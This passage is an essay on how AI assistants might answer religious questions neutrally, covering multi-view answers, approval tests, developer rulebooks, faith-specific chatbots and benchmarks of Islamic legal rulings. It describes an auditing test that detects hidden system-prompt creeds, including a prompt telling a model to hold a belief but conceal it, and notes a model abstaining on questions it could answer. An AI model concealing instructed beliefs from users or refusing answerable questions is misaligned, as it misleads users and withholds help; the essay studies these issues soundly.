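Fisher and colleagues quote Rawls as saying that the state should do nothing "intended to favor or promote any particular comprehensive doctrine". This is neutrality of aim, and a developer has it if it isn't trying to make users more religious, less religious, or religious in a different way.

The assistant would have neutrality of procedure if it reached its answers by following rules that people could justify without assuming that any doctrine is true, such as describing each religion from sources its own followers accept. Neutrality of effect would require it to make no doctrine more or less likely to gain followers.

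Suppose a developer with no religious agenda trains a model mostly on English text, and the model explains Christianity in detail but gives Jainism, an ancient Indian religion, one vague sentence. The procedure isn't neutral, even though the developer's aim is. If the developer fixed this, the effects could still be uneven. A young man in a strict religious community might learn from an answer that sets out several views that thoughtful people deny what his parents taught him, and eventually leave. Someone who grew up among people of many faiths would learn little from the same answer. Isolated communities would probably lose more members than others.

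*Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) reports that Rawls thought nobody could achieve all three kinds of neutrality. He considered neutrality of effect impossible because institutions such as schools influence people's outlook regardless of intent. A multi-view assistant can't be neutral in effect either, since people who repeatedly see religion presented as a list of options may come to think of it as a matter of choice. Developers can promise neutral aims and work towards neutral procedures, but they should tell religious communities plainly that they can't promise neutral effects.

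### Eight ways to come close

Fisher and colleagues think nobody can be fully neutral about politics, and most of their reasons also apply to religion. Anyone who values neutrality also values tolerance and civility, which some doctrines rank below other things. The middle ground between two opposing views is a position too. An agnostic who says that nobody can know whether God exists contradicts both the believer and the atheist who claim to know. Silence tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Training adds biases from the text and from the people who rate the model's answers. Even a model that is neutral on average can be biased in a particular reply.

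These reasons show that an assistant must make some commitments about values, but not that it must say whether God exists. Fisher and colleagues borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and describe eight ways to approximate it. The table applies them to the question "Is the Qur'an the word of God?"

| Level | Method | What would happen | Main drawback |
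|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | The assistant declines to answer. | The user learns nothing. |
| One answer | Avoidance | It says that the Qur'an has 114 chapters. | It looks evasive, and the choice of facts may hint at a view. |
| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | It explains what Muslims, Christians, Jews and atheists think. | Someone has to decide which views are reasonable, and the answer gets long. |
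| One answer | Output transparency | It says yes or no, and warns that this is one side's view. | The answer may sway people despite the warning. |
| One system | Uniform neutrality | It gives Muslims and Christians the same answer, and treats the same question about the Bible alike. | It ignores what a particular user needs. |
| One system | Reflective neutrality | It says yes to a Muslim and no to a Christian. | It reinforces what people already believe. |
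| One system | System transparency | The company publishes tests of how the assistant leans on religion. | Users who know about a bias can still absorb it. |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | A Muslim assistant says yes, an atheist one says no, and people choose. | Small religions may not be able to afford an assistant. |

They call a multi-view answer "reasonable pluralism." They rate each method on whether it is useful, safe, clear and fair, and whether it leaves the user in control. No method passes all five tests. Multi-view answers fail on safety and clarity, while uniform neutrality fails only on user control.

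An assistant can combine those two methods, since one concerns a single answer and the other concerns the whole system. It would then give all three mourners the same list. Listing several views doesn't guarantee uniformity, because an assistant could put the Catholic view first for Catholics and last for everyone else. Developers can't assume uniformity either. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) reports that leading models respond differently to a question about converting from one religion to another when the two religions are swapped.

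Under reflective neutrality, the assistant would tell each of the three mourners that their view is right, and the three replies couldn't all be sincere. Neutrality through diversity resembles the earlier case of two companies, one with a theist assistant and the other with a naturalist one. It would work only if people knew which kind they were talking to.

### Asking both sides whether they approve

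Stray and colleagues test an answer for neutrality by showing it to people who disagree about the question. From all the answers an assistant could give, they rule out any answer if another would please one side more without pleasing the other less. The remaining answers form what economists call the Pareto frontier, and the most neutral of them is the one that the two sides approve of most equally.

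The study covers 20 disputed policy questions in the United States, including abortion, gun control and immigration. For each question, the researchers took ten prompts from Reddit posts, some neutral and some heated, and generated eight answers to each prompt. Five were the default answers of GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT 5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced answer, which included a short paragraph from each side and ended by acknowledging reasonable disagreement. Each of 7,434 American participants stated a position on four issues and rated one answer about each, without knowing which model had written it. These are the average approval scores for GPT 5.4's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

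| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

People on each side approved of the balanced answer almost as much as of one that argued their own case. The balanced answer was the most neutral of the eight on 60% of the issues, and no other answer was the most neutral on more than 15%. Abortion was the main exception, since conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their side. The researchers say that people in such cases disapproved of including the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers that there "are not two sides of this coin".

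Nobody in the study rated an answer about God or the afterlife. Religious groups might be more tolerant than political ones, because a Catholic and a Buddhist don't have to live under the same law about the soul, or less tolerant, if they regard a false doctrine as a danger to the person who hears it. The result for conservatives on abortion, the issue in the study closest to religion, is a reason for caution.

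The test also has to work for more than two sides. Stray and colleagues say it can, and suggest choosing the sides by how many people hold each view. If an answer has room for *k* views, their method guarantees a place to any sufficiently like-minded group that makes up at least 1/*k* of the population. An answer with five views would therefore guarantee a place only to groups with at least a fifth of the population, and an answer would need room for fifty views to guarantee a place to a religion with 2%. The choice of population also matters, because a list that represents India would be very different from one that represents Brazil.

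The study used one survey question per issue to divide people into two sides. No single question does this for religion, because Buddhists agree with Catholics that death is not the end, but agree with atheists that there are no souls.

Designers would also have to decide what "most equally" means. Suppose a multi-view answer about death scored 0.90 with Catholics, 0.70 with Buddhists and 0.62 with atheists, and a vague reply about living on in people's memories scored 0.61, 0.61 and 0.63. Atheists slightly prefer the vague reply, so both answers are on the frontier. The vague reply wins if the rule is to minimize the gap between groups, but the multi-view answer wins, 0.62 to 0.61, if the rule is to maximize the least satisfied group's score. The researchers got similar results with both kinds of rule, but the second seems safer for religion, where a reply that says nothing can easily keep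 the gap small by barely offending anyone.

Followers of most religions would probably approve of an account that left out their religion's worst episodes, so their approval doesn't show that an account is accurate. Stray and colleagues expect the other side to object to misleading claims. That is plausible for gun control, where both sides know the arguments, but few atheists or Catholics know enough about Jainism to notice that an account of it is too flattering. A developer could still use the test on drafts by asking people from many traditions whether an answer is fair to them and having scholars check the facts.

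### What developers prescribe

OpenAI publishes the rules for its models in its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says the models should help users make their own decisions and avoid "steering users with an agenda". TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes the 2025 version's section on objectivity, which calls for "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources without imposing an editorial stance", and this is close to a definition of a multi-view answer. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists this section among the user-level rules, which users can override, so a Catholic could ask for Catholic answers.

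Another post, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, gives a reason for letting users and developers decide so much. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The passage is about obeying instructions, but a company with that worry would have at least as much reason not to adjudicate theology.

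Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is a long document about the character the company wants Claude to have. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* says that the company uses the document at various stages of training, and that Claude uses it to write some of the training data. In the document, Askell and Carlsmith observe that "Political, religious, and other controversial subjects often involve deeply held beliefs" and that reasonable people disagree about these subjects. They want Claude to offer balanced perspectives where relevant and to be wary of promoting its own views, though they don't forbid it to share them. They are concerned that Claude talks to so many people at once that nudging them could affect society far more than one person's opinions would.

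Askell and Carlsmith also admit that their approach to ethics "is not fully neutral across different ethical and philosophical positions". Where they can't be neutral, they aim for value judgements that a wide range of people can feel reasonably comfortable with. This aim resembles both Rawls's search for acceptable terms and the approval test.

*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) found "almost no mentions of religion" in the constitution and the 2025 Model Spec. The constitution names religion in its sentence about controversial subjects, but its detailed instructions on even-handedness concern "political and social topics". Under one of them, Claude should try to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, but whether a woman's soul survived her death isn't clearly an empirical or moral question. Someone applying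 the constitution to it would have to reason by analogy, and would probably conclude that Claude should present several views.

Wingate and colleagues also found that when models answer everyday ethical questions, they mention religion less often than people expect. The researchers suspect this is a side effect of training rather than a policy, and they ask developers to adopt an explicit one. They write that "secularism is not necessarily neutrality". Their request is fair, since a company that has written detailed guidance about political opinions could also write a page about religious ones.

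About 15 religious thinkers met with Anthropic in late March 2026 to help refine its constitution, Scientific American reports. The first participants were Christian, and a meeting in late April included people from Jewish, Hindu, Mormon, Sikh and Greek Orthodox traditions. In October, *Anthropic consults Hindu monk to discuss AI ethics* (Ramesh, 2026) reported a further consultation. Scientific American's list doesn't mention Muslims or Buddhists, though it may be incomplete. If Anthropic hasn't consulted Muslims, that is a serious gap, because Islam is the world's second-largest religion.

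Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University who took part in March, thought the company was sincere but said it wasn't clear what would happen to the information afterwards. Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at the University of Oxford, suggested judging such companies by their actions and business incentives instead of trying to work out whether they are sincere. By her standard, the meetings will have mattered if later versions of the constitution, or Claude's answers, treat religion differently.

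### Who writes the list

Someone has to decide which views to include in an answer that presents several. Rawls would include the reasonable ones, but Fisher and colleagues point out that he left "reasonable" vague on purpose. Wikipedia's editors have a similar problem when they exclude fringe positions, but they can argue about it one article at a time, while an assistant needs a rule that works for any question a user might ask.

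Selecting views by their number of followers favours large religions. Selecting them by the strength of their arguments would require the assistant to judge those arguments, which the format was supposed to avoid. One workable compromise is to include the views most common where the user lives and any the user has mentioned, then offer others. This still involves a choice, but the developer can publish the rule and let people criticise it.

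An assistant can list the views in random order, since alphabetical order would always put atheism ahead of Buddhism and Christianity. Wording needs more care than order, because "Muslims claim" and "scientists have found" give different impressions before the reader reaches the content.

A list can also suggest that its options have equal support. If an assistant put the belief that the earth is six thousand years old beside the geologists' figure of about 4.5 billion, a reader could think that scientists were divided. The assistant should give the geologists' figure as the answer and report the belief as a belief. A list is more suitable for the question of whether people have souls, because no test that everyone accepts settles it, but the views may still be far from equally probable. The assistant can say that it isn't ranking them and mention relevant evidence, such as the effects of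 brain damage on memory and personality. But the more evidence it mentions, the more its selection matters, and readers may take the selection for a verdict.

Models can also present several views when they should answer directly. Fisher and colleagues tested several models on questions based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and thought these questions deserved direct answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, gave a multi-view answer to 68.8% of them. The declaration includes the freedom to change one's religion. A teenager whose parents are threatening her for leaving their religion needs to hear that she has this right, and a survey of opinions about apostasy could put her in more danger.

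### Counsel or a catalogue

The sharpest criticism of multi-view answers comes from The Gospel Coalition, an American evangelical organisation. Its *My Manifesto on AI and Religion* considers how an assistant should answer "Did Jesus rise from the dead?" It rejects a plain yes or no. Christians might be glad to hear yes, it argues, but the same technology might also conclude that Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, was a true prophet. It concludes that a reply setting out what Christianity, Islam, Judaism and sceptics each hold "pleases no parties".

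The essay considers four parties: AI companies, policymakers, the religions and the user. The religions object to this approach because an assistant can't explain a central doctrine properly in 150 words, and because the format presents the options as roughly equal. Their complaints expose the company to criticism from policymakers and users. The essay proposes that the assistant answer at length from the perspective of the religion the question is about, say that it is doing so, and offer other perspectives at the end.

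The results on political questions count against the claim that balanced answers please nobody, since people on both sides rated them nearly 0.7. Participants strongly disliked only 4% of balanced answers, compared with 14% of one-sided ones. But those questions had only two sides, and a religious question may have six or more. Participants were also rating replies to other people's posts. A bystander may admire a balanced reply that would be of little use to the person who asked, especially if that person is grieving. So the essay's point about length still holds, especially for people who want advice.

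An assistant can give some advice without endorsing any of the views. A lawyer who doesn't know how a court will rule can still tell a client what to do in either case. Similarly, the assistant can tell the Catholic that a Mass may help her mother if her Church is right and that she will lose little if it is wrong, which is enough for her to decide. Conditional advice works less well when the choice requires a large sacrifice or the views recommend opposite things, as when a family has to choose between cremation and burial and each side thinks the other choice wrongs the dead.

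### What the three mourners would read

An assistant that gave all three mourners the same multi-view answer, with the views in random order, might write this:

> I'm sorry about your mother. People answer this question differently, and nobody has found a test that settles it for everyone. Many Hindus believe her true self lives on and will take another body. People who think the mind depends entirely on the brain believe her life has ended, though what she did still matters. Catholics believe her soul survives, awaits the resurrection of the body, and may be helped by prayer. Muslims believe her soul is waiting for the day when God will raise and judge the dead. Most Buddhist schools teach that she never had a permanent self, but that the causes at work in her life continue in another one. I can say more about any of these views, or about the reasons people give for them.

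This leaves out Jews, whose views on the subject vary, and everyone who believes that the dead stay close to their families as ancestors.

The Catholic would get one accurate sentence on her Church's teaching, along with four other views she hadn't asked about. If she mentioned she was thinking of having a Mass said, the assistant could give her the conditional advice and help her arrange it. She might still feel that it had answered her question about her mother with a lesson in comparative religion.

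The Buddhist would recognise his own view, but the sentence doesn't say when rebirth happens, which may matter to him. Tibetan Buddhists believe that up to 49 days can pass between death and the next life, and they perform rites for the dead during that time. Theravada Buddhists, who are the majority in Thailand and Sri Lanka, traditionally hold that rebirth is immediate. He would have to ask a second question to find out what he could do for his mother now.

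The atheist would see that the assistant had included her view and hadn't mocked it. But she might feel outvoted, because according to four of the five views, something of her mother continues. That ratio depends on how finely the assistant divides the religions, and would have been one to one if it had grouped them as "religious views". She might also complain that the assistant left out the evidence from neuroscience, her main reason for thinking that her mother is gone. If the assistant included that evidence, it would also have to give the main reasons for the other four views, and the reply would be several times as long.

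## Answering from within the user's own tradition

The multi-view answer gave the Catholic mourner one sentence about her Church's teaching and several about religions she doesn't belong to. If she has told the assistant she is Catholic, it could devote the whole reply to Catholicism, starting from premises she accepts, consulting the authorities she trusts, and working out what follows for her mother.

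Suppose a Catholic asks whether she may have a Mass said for her late mother, who stopped going to church thirty years ago. An assistant working from Catholic sources can look up canon law, which lets a priest offer Mass for anyone, living or dead, and tell her yes. A list of what Muslims, Buddhists and atheists think about death would not answer her question.

Some religious users complain that AI doesn't answer them from within their own tradition. An executive at Gloo, a faith-technology company, writes in *AI comes with a built in worldview Christians need to understand it* (Religion News Service, 2025) that most models give secular or generic spiritual guidance even when the question is explicitly Christian. Gloo has a commercial interest in making this complaint, but it is easy to understand.

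The Gospel Coalition proposes that an assistant answer from the perspective of the religion a question is about. This doesn't work for "Does anything of my mother still exist?", which isn't about any particular religion, so the assistant has to know something about the person asking.

### Reporting a doctrine or asserting it

An assistant can report a doctrine ("Catholic teaching holds that the soul survives death") or speak as a believer ("Your mother's soul has survived"). The first statement is true as long as the Church teaches this, even if no one has a soul, while the second is true only if the user's mother had one.

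An assistant that thinks there is a 10% chance that souls exist can sincerely tell a Catholic what Catholicism teaches about the soul, and can give a Buddhist and an atheist similar reports of their own traditions without contradicting itself.

The assistant can also reason from Catholic premises that it doubts, as in the conditional advice about the Mass. This lets it help with questions that no catechism answers, provided it says which premises come from the Church and which steps are its own.

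In a long reply, readers can lose track of whether the assistant is describing a tradition's view or stating its own. The Gospel Coalition would label an answer about the resurrection as Christian in its opening paragraph, but several hundred words later a reader may take "the tomb was empty" for the assistant's own view. Repeating "Christians argue that" at the important claims would prevent this with only a few extra words.

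Some chatbots speak as believers by design. Zheng et al. (2026) write in *In God We Trust In AI We Ask* that millions of people use chatbots presented as spiritual guides or even deities. Others play a character, such as the Martin Luther chatbot mentioned in Scientific American's *God Chatbots Offer Spiritual Insights on Demand. What Could Go Wrong?* Hardly anyone will think they are talking to the real Luther, so the chatbot's professions of faith are no more deceptive than an actor's. But a chatbot that tells a grieving woman "I will pray for your mother" may lead her to believe that someone will pray. In The Star's *Should our artificial intelligence models believe in God?* (2026), Edmund Yong, a director of the Generative AI Association of Malaysia, writes that AI doesn't pray or worship and that we shouldn't let it speak as though it does. That is a good objection even if Catholicism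 is true, because the chatbot still wouldn't be praying for her mother.

### How developers build it

The simplest method is an instruction in the system prompt, the text a model receives before the user's first message. A developer can tell the model to answer from Catholic sources and attribute what it takes from them, which produces reports of Catholic teaching. Telling the model that it is a Catholic tends to make it assert that teaching as true. Alternatively, the user can state her religion once in a profile, which the assistant consults in every conversation. An assistant could also guess her religion from her questions, but Protestants and students writing essays ask about purgatory too.

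A third method is retrieval, in which the system searches a collection of the tradition's texts for relevant passages and the model bases its answer on them. Holm's *Ethical AI in Islamic Studies* compared one such system, Usul.ai, with three general chatbots on three questions about Islam. Usul.ai scored 8 out of 9, DeepSeek 6, ChatGPT 4 and Mistral's Le Chat 2. This is weak evidence that retrieval helps, because there were only three questions and one marker. When asked whether Islamic law lets non-Muslims in a Muslim-majority country drink alcohol, ChatGPT answered yes, under certain conditions, and DeepSeek answered no. Both cited the same book, Ibn Qudama's *al-Mughni*, so a citation doesn't show that an answer follows from its source.

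Raihan Khan, a student in Kolkata, launched QuranGPT on the first day of Ramadan in 2023, and heavy traffic crashed it overnight. According to The National's *Religious GPT* (2023), it used GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of OpenAI's general-purpose models. Shia Toolkit, which makes the *Shia Ithna Asheri Toolkit* app for Shia Muslims, describes the app's chatbot, hyder.ai, as "exclusively trained on Shia Islamic teachings". It first gave the chatbot 400,000 "data points" and later 1.5 million, but does not explain what a data point is. Asia Times (2026) also lists chatbots for Catholics, Jews, Hindus and Sikhs.

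Having the right scripture doesn't guarantee good advice. Khan saw that when someone asked QuranGPT, "Can I beat my wife?", it urged discussion and non-violence. But Gita GPT, a Hindu chatbot, has condoned killing in defence of one's dharma, or duty, and cited the *Bhagavad Gita*. The chatbot may have quoted the text correctly, since Krishna calls for war in it, but it left out the long tradition of commentary on how Hindus should apply the passage.

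### One religion, four answers

A Sunni Muslim whose mother died abroad might ask whether to perform the funeral prayer without the body present. The Maliki and Hanafi schools of law hold that Islam doesn't prescribe this. They accept that the Prophet Muhammad prayed this way for the Najashi, a ruler of Abyssinia, but regard that as a privilege unique to the Prophet. The Shafi'i and Hanbali schools hold that Islam does prescribe it, and that anyone who calls it a privilege has to produce evidence. An assistant that presents either ruling as "the Islamic answer" sides with two schools against the other two.

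This question comes from *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models can answer according to a particular school. Its 120 questions come from rulings on prayer, fasting, purification, marriage and divorce, almsgiving and pilgrimage in a Kuwaiti encyclopedia of Islamic law. Each question has an answer for each of the four schools, in Arabic and in English, which makes 960 items. GPT-4o marked the models' answers as correct, partly correct or wrong, and people checked a tenth of them. The table leaves out the partly correct answers.

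| Model | English, correct | English, wrong | Arabic, correct | Arabic, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46% | 17% | 28% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 16% | 26% | 23% |
| Fanar | 37% | 26% | 28% | 24% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24% | 38% | 6% | 58% |
| Allam | 24% | 40% | 9% | 46% |
| Aya Expanse | 15% | 39% | 7% | 47% |

Every model, including Fanar and Allam, which were built for both Arabic and English, gave fewer fully correct answers in Arabic, the language of the original rulings. In English, GPT-4o's accuracy varied by school. It answered 56% of Hanafi questions fully correctly, 49% of Hanbali, 41% of Shafi'i and 37% of Maliki. The researchers suspect that the web has more Hanafi material. If so, a Maliki in Morocco gets less reliable answers than a Hanafi in Pakistan, and neither can tell.

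The scores are probably a little harsh, because an answer could lose marks for adding relevant information. The models are also old, and newer ones may well do much better. A developer counting on that improvement should still check the results for each school.

Atif and colleagues then took a tenth of the questions and told the three best models to say "I don't know" if they had the slightest doubt. They used a mild and a strict version of the warning. In the strict one, the user pleads that a mistake will put the user in prison. With the mild version, GPT-4o never abstained in English and got about 45% of its answers wrong. Gemini abstained on 20% of the English questions and got 40% wrong, and Fanar abstained on 25% and got 48% wrong. In Arabic, Gemini abstained on 90% and got only about 1% wrong. The strict version brought Fanar's abstentions in Arabic to 84%, but in English it abstained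 on only 4% and got 54% wrong. GPT-4o abstained on 38% of the Arabic questions and still got 30% wrong. (These figures have no category for partly correct answers, so they aren't comparable with the table.)

One standard is that a model should abstain whenever it would otherwise answer wrongly. By that standard, GPT-4o missed every abstention it should have made in English under the mild warning, and Gemini missed almost none in Arabic. But Gemini had been at least partly right on 77% of the Arabic questions without a warning, so it must have declined many that it could have helped with. Whether it abstained seems to have depended more on the language of the question than on whether it could answer correctly.

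### Who speaks for the tradition

Muslim jurists have long treated disagreement between schools as legitimate. Ahmad (2026), in *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models*, worries that chatbots hide this disagreement, because they give a single fluent answer in which a disputed ruling, a weakly attested saying of the Prophet and an invention sound equally authoritative. Ahmad recommends that chatbots name the school they are following and show several opinions where authorities differ. Ansari Chat, an open-source Islamic chatbot, already offers multiple scholarly views. The Gospel Coalition has a similar rule, under which a chatbot would answer from a single perspective only on basic doctrines that nearly everyone in the tradition accepts.

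Within each religion, an advisor therefore again has to present several views, and someone again has to decide which ones to include. Developers can divide the traditions more finely, but there is no obvious place to stop. Ismaili Gnosis, an organisation within one branch of Shia Islam, runs a chatbot that answers only from the organisation's own database.

An assistant can ask a Muslim user which school or scholar she follows and name the source of its answer, without settling who speaks for Islam. It should also distinguish official teaching from what members believe. "Catholic teaching forbids contraception" is accurate, but "Catholics reject contraception" is false of many Catholics, possibly including the user.

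For some questions, the tradition itself requires a human adviser. Many Shia Muslims follow a *marja*, a senior scholar whose rulings guide them. Zahra Takhshid argues in *ChatGPT and the Marjaʿ* (Berkman Klein Center, 2025) that AI can help with routine religious queries but lacks contextual understanding. In the Grand Mosque in Mecca, Saudi authorities have installed robots that answer pilgrims' questions and can connect them to a scholar by video, which seems a sensible division of labour.

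### Whether it is honest

The Catholic's answer describes a soul in need of prayer, while the Buddhist's describes a rebirth without a soul. If they compared answers, they might conclude that the assistant tells people whatever they want to hear.

If both replies are reports, they are consistent and may both be true, but they can still mislead. A doctor who tells a frightened patient "Homeopaths say this will cure you" has said nothing false, but the patient will probably think the doctor recommends it. The Catholic asked whether anything of her mother exists, and she could mistake a report of her Church's teaching for an answer to that question.

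When a Catholic asks for advice, the assistant can tell her that it is answering from Catholic teaching because she is Catholic, and that it would answer a Buddhist from Buddhist teaching. Then she would not be surprised to see the answer it gave a Buddhist. If the assistant spoke to each of them as a fellow believer, comparing the answers would show that it had misled at least one of them.

### Flattery, isolation and the other side

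Philosophers have proposed a related kind of system, the artificial moral advisor, which helps people reason from their own values. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that people often fall short of their own standards because of bias, emotion or the complexity of a decision, and that an AI could help them think it through. If the Buddhist, who values non-violence and detachment, were about to sue his brother over their mother's house, an advisor could ask him how the lawsuit fits with those values.

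Landes and colleagues distinguish advisors that act as moral authorities from "inspiration machines", which ask questions and leave the reasoning to the user. Leuenberger warns that even a good personal advisor may hold people back by extrapolating from what they already believe, and prefers an advisor that exposes them to competing views. Ahmad similarly worries that Islamic chatbots could leave Sunni and Shia users in separate echo chambers.

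An assistant can answer from within a user's tradition without flattering her. If a Catholic user wants to scatter her mother's ashes at sea, a flattering assistant will find some way to approve. An assistant that reports Church teaching faithfully will tell her that the Church permits cremation but not scattering the ashes. Isolation is a more serious problem than flattery, because even an accurate account of Catholicism can be the only religious perspective she ever hears.

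Hohnen-Ford and colleagues built a prototype called CONSIDER that does roughly the opposite of what a personal advisor does. They designed it for radical moral disagreements, which are bound up with people's identities, have no principled middle ground, and extend to what counts as evidence. The user picks a topic such as abortion or war. One AI agent asks what she believes, why, and how strongly, and she confirms or corrects its summary. A second agent writes a profile of someone who holds an opposing view, including that person's core values and main reason for rejecting hers. A third argues with her from that profile. Other models then analyse the conversation and show her where the two sides agreed and how far she acknowledged uncertainty. Without a profile written beforehand, the model arguing with her might drift towards agreeing or merely reverse whatever she said.

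CONSIDER does not aim to change the user's mind. Its designers follow John Stuart Mill, who argued that an opposing view may be right or partly right, and that answering even a wholly wrong one helps people understand their own view. Sixteen experts tried CONSIDER in February 2026, but nobody has yet measured whether it helps users. Its designers admit that it might entrench people's opinions or teach them to describe their values in the system's words. They also say it assumes liberal norms of open debate, which some religious communities don't share.

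A similar tool could give the Catholic a well-informed Buddhist to argue with. She might welcome that next year, but probably not in the week of the funeral. Until she wants that debate, an assistant can answer from within her tradition and end by offering to discuss other views.

### Users who are unsure what they are

A profile that lists a user as Catholic may be out of date. If the mourner has begun to wonder whether God exists, an assistant that keeps answering her from the catechism treats her doubt as a problem to be solved within Catholicism. Other people belong to two traditions, or grew up in one and married into another.

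The tradition should therefore be a setting that the user can see and change. When a question suggests that the setting no longer fits, the assistant should ask what the user wants, for example, "Would you like to hear how Catholic writers have dealt with this doubt, or a wider range of views?" For someone who really is between faiths, an answer that presents several views is the better starting point, and advice on conversion needs particular care. The hardest case is a teenager whose parents chose the setting and locked it.

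### Creeds that governments and companies choose

Governments can also choose the setting. Malaysia's first national principle is belief in God, and Yong asks whether the country's state-backed AI should reflect it. If so, he foresees the awkward question "Which God?" Malaysia already has NurAI, which Zetrix promotes in *The World's First Shariah-Aligned LLM*. According to Gizmodo's *Saudi AI Firm Launches Halal Chatbot*, the Saudi company Humain says its chatbot is fluent in "Islamic culture, values and heritage". The Fatwa Council of the United Arab Emirates has a chatbot that answers common questions from a fixed body of texts.

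A fatwa council does nothing wrong by telling Muslims what it has ruled, since they know who is speaking and presumably want to know. But Rawls's argument would apply directly if a Malaysian Buddhist had to use an assistant for public services and it gave her the state's theology.

A user can object to an assistant's creed if she knows about it. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) adapts a statistical test to detect hidden creeds. An auditor asks an assistant the same general questions many times on two dates. Software converts each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages the replies from each date, and measures how similar the two averages are. It then repeatedly shuffles replies between the two batches to see how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large. If that almost never happens, something about the assistant has changed.

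Kröger and Barkett tried out the test by comparing neutral system prompts with religious ones, such as one telling the model that it was a Christian who believed the Bible. In about a quarter of the 100 comparisons for each model, the prompt stayed the same. The test was right in 95% of cases for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and 98% for Claude Sonnet 4. It did at least as well when the prompt told the model to believe a political conspiracy theory but not to mention it. It was also right in all 50 comparisons using Grok 4's long system prompt, some of which included a version they had rewritten to favour conservative Christianity.

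The test shows only that an assistant's answers have changed, and even a typing error in the prompt can trigger it. Somebody still has to read the replies to tell whether they have become more Christian. The test also needs a record from before the change, so it would find nothing if a government had built in its creed from the first day. In that case, nothing can substitute for requiring operators to publish their religious instructions.

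### What the three mourners would hear

The Catholic might receive this reply:

> I'm sorry about your mother. You told me you're Catholic, so I'll answer from Catholic teaching. The Church teaches that her soul lives on and awaits the resurrection of the body. It also teaches that many people who die in God's friendship still need purification, and that the living can help them by prayer, above all by the Mass. It doesn't claim to know whether your mother needs that help. Your parish office can arrange a Mass for her. I can also tell you how other people answer your question, if you'd like.

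This is far more useful to her than one sentence in a list, though it still doesn't tell her whether the Church is right.

The assistant would need to ask the Buddhist which school he follows. If he said Theravada, it could tell him that on the traditional view the person who died has already been reborn. Families often offer food to monks and dedicate the merit to the dead. One early discourse teaches that such gifts reach the dead only if they have been reborn as hungry ghosts, but families make them without knowing where their relatives have been reborn. The assistant could tell him this and suggest that he talk to a monk.

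For the atheist, the assistant has no catechism or school to consult. Once she has said she believes the mind ends with the brain, the assistant could reply that, on this view, her mother isn't lonely or in pain, and that everything her mother did for her still happened. That may comfort her, but she already knew what her view implies. If she asked because she had started to doubt that view, the assistant has only repeated it to her.

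## Whose disagreement should count, and on which questions

An assistant can report Catholic teaching to a Catholic without deciding whether the Church is right, but if it adjusts its own confidence to informed opinion, it first has to decide whose opinion is informed. That choice matters more than the averaging rule. The three mourners' credences in survival after death averaged 0.65. Adding two Catholics with the same credence as the first would raise the average to 0.78, while adding two atheists with the same credence as the first atheist would lower it to 0.41.

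The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses whether the people who reject a belief are better placed to judge it than the people who accept it. An epistemic superior on a question is someone more likely than you to answer it correctly, and an inferior is someone less likely, so the same person can be your superior on one question and your inferior on another. A sportswriter who has written several books on baseball history is probably your superior on who the greatest player was. A child who thinks hell is at the centre of the earth is your inferior on that subject.

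### How well placed an assistant is

An assistant probably knows more than a Catholic mourning her mother about what the Church teaches on purgatory, since it has learned from more catechisms and commentaries than she could read in a lifetime. She knows far more about what her mother believed and would have wanted. It is harder to say which of them is the better judge of whether anything of her mother still exists, because some of the factors that make someone a good judge favor the assistant and others favor her.

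The assistant knows more of the arguments than the user does, and it can follow a long one without getting tired or upset. But she may have thought about death for decades, while the assistant usually spends seconds on the question, though a developer could let it work for hours. She has also prayed, and the assistant hasn't. That is a serious gap in the assistant's evidence if God answers prayer, but it may not be a gap if nobody is listening, so they can't agree on how much her experience counts until they agree about God.

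The user and the assistant may both be biased. She was brought up Catholic and wants her mother to still exist. The assistant's opinions come from human texts and from later training in which its developer rewarded some replies over others. If the people rating its replies preferred caution about religion, it may have learned to sound unsure out of politeness. Its "I don't know whether there is a God" would then reflect the raters' preferences and be very weak evidence about the strength of the arguments.

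In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus doubts that a user can estimate a chatbot's reliability at all, because its accuracy varies with the topic and the wording of the question, and the company may change the model between conversations. Magnus also argues that a chatbot is "just not the sort of thing which could be an authority", because it has a model of what people say but no independent contact with what they are talking about. For example, a model trained on chess commentary as well as chess games might answer a request for a move with an anecdote about Bobby Fischer.

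Magnus was writing about the models of 2023 and 2024, and the general claim now looks too strong. It is still somewhat plausible for religion, which an assistant knows only through other people's words. But a philosopher who has never had a religious experience is in much the same position, and we don't usually conclude that her opinion about God is worthless.

### Whether success in mathematics carries over

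In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so people can accept the result without trusting Claude.

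A model that writes a thousand bad proofs and one good one has succeeded, because a proof checker rejects the bad ones. Metaphysics has no such checker, so we would have to find the one good argument about the soul among a thousand bad ones ourselves.

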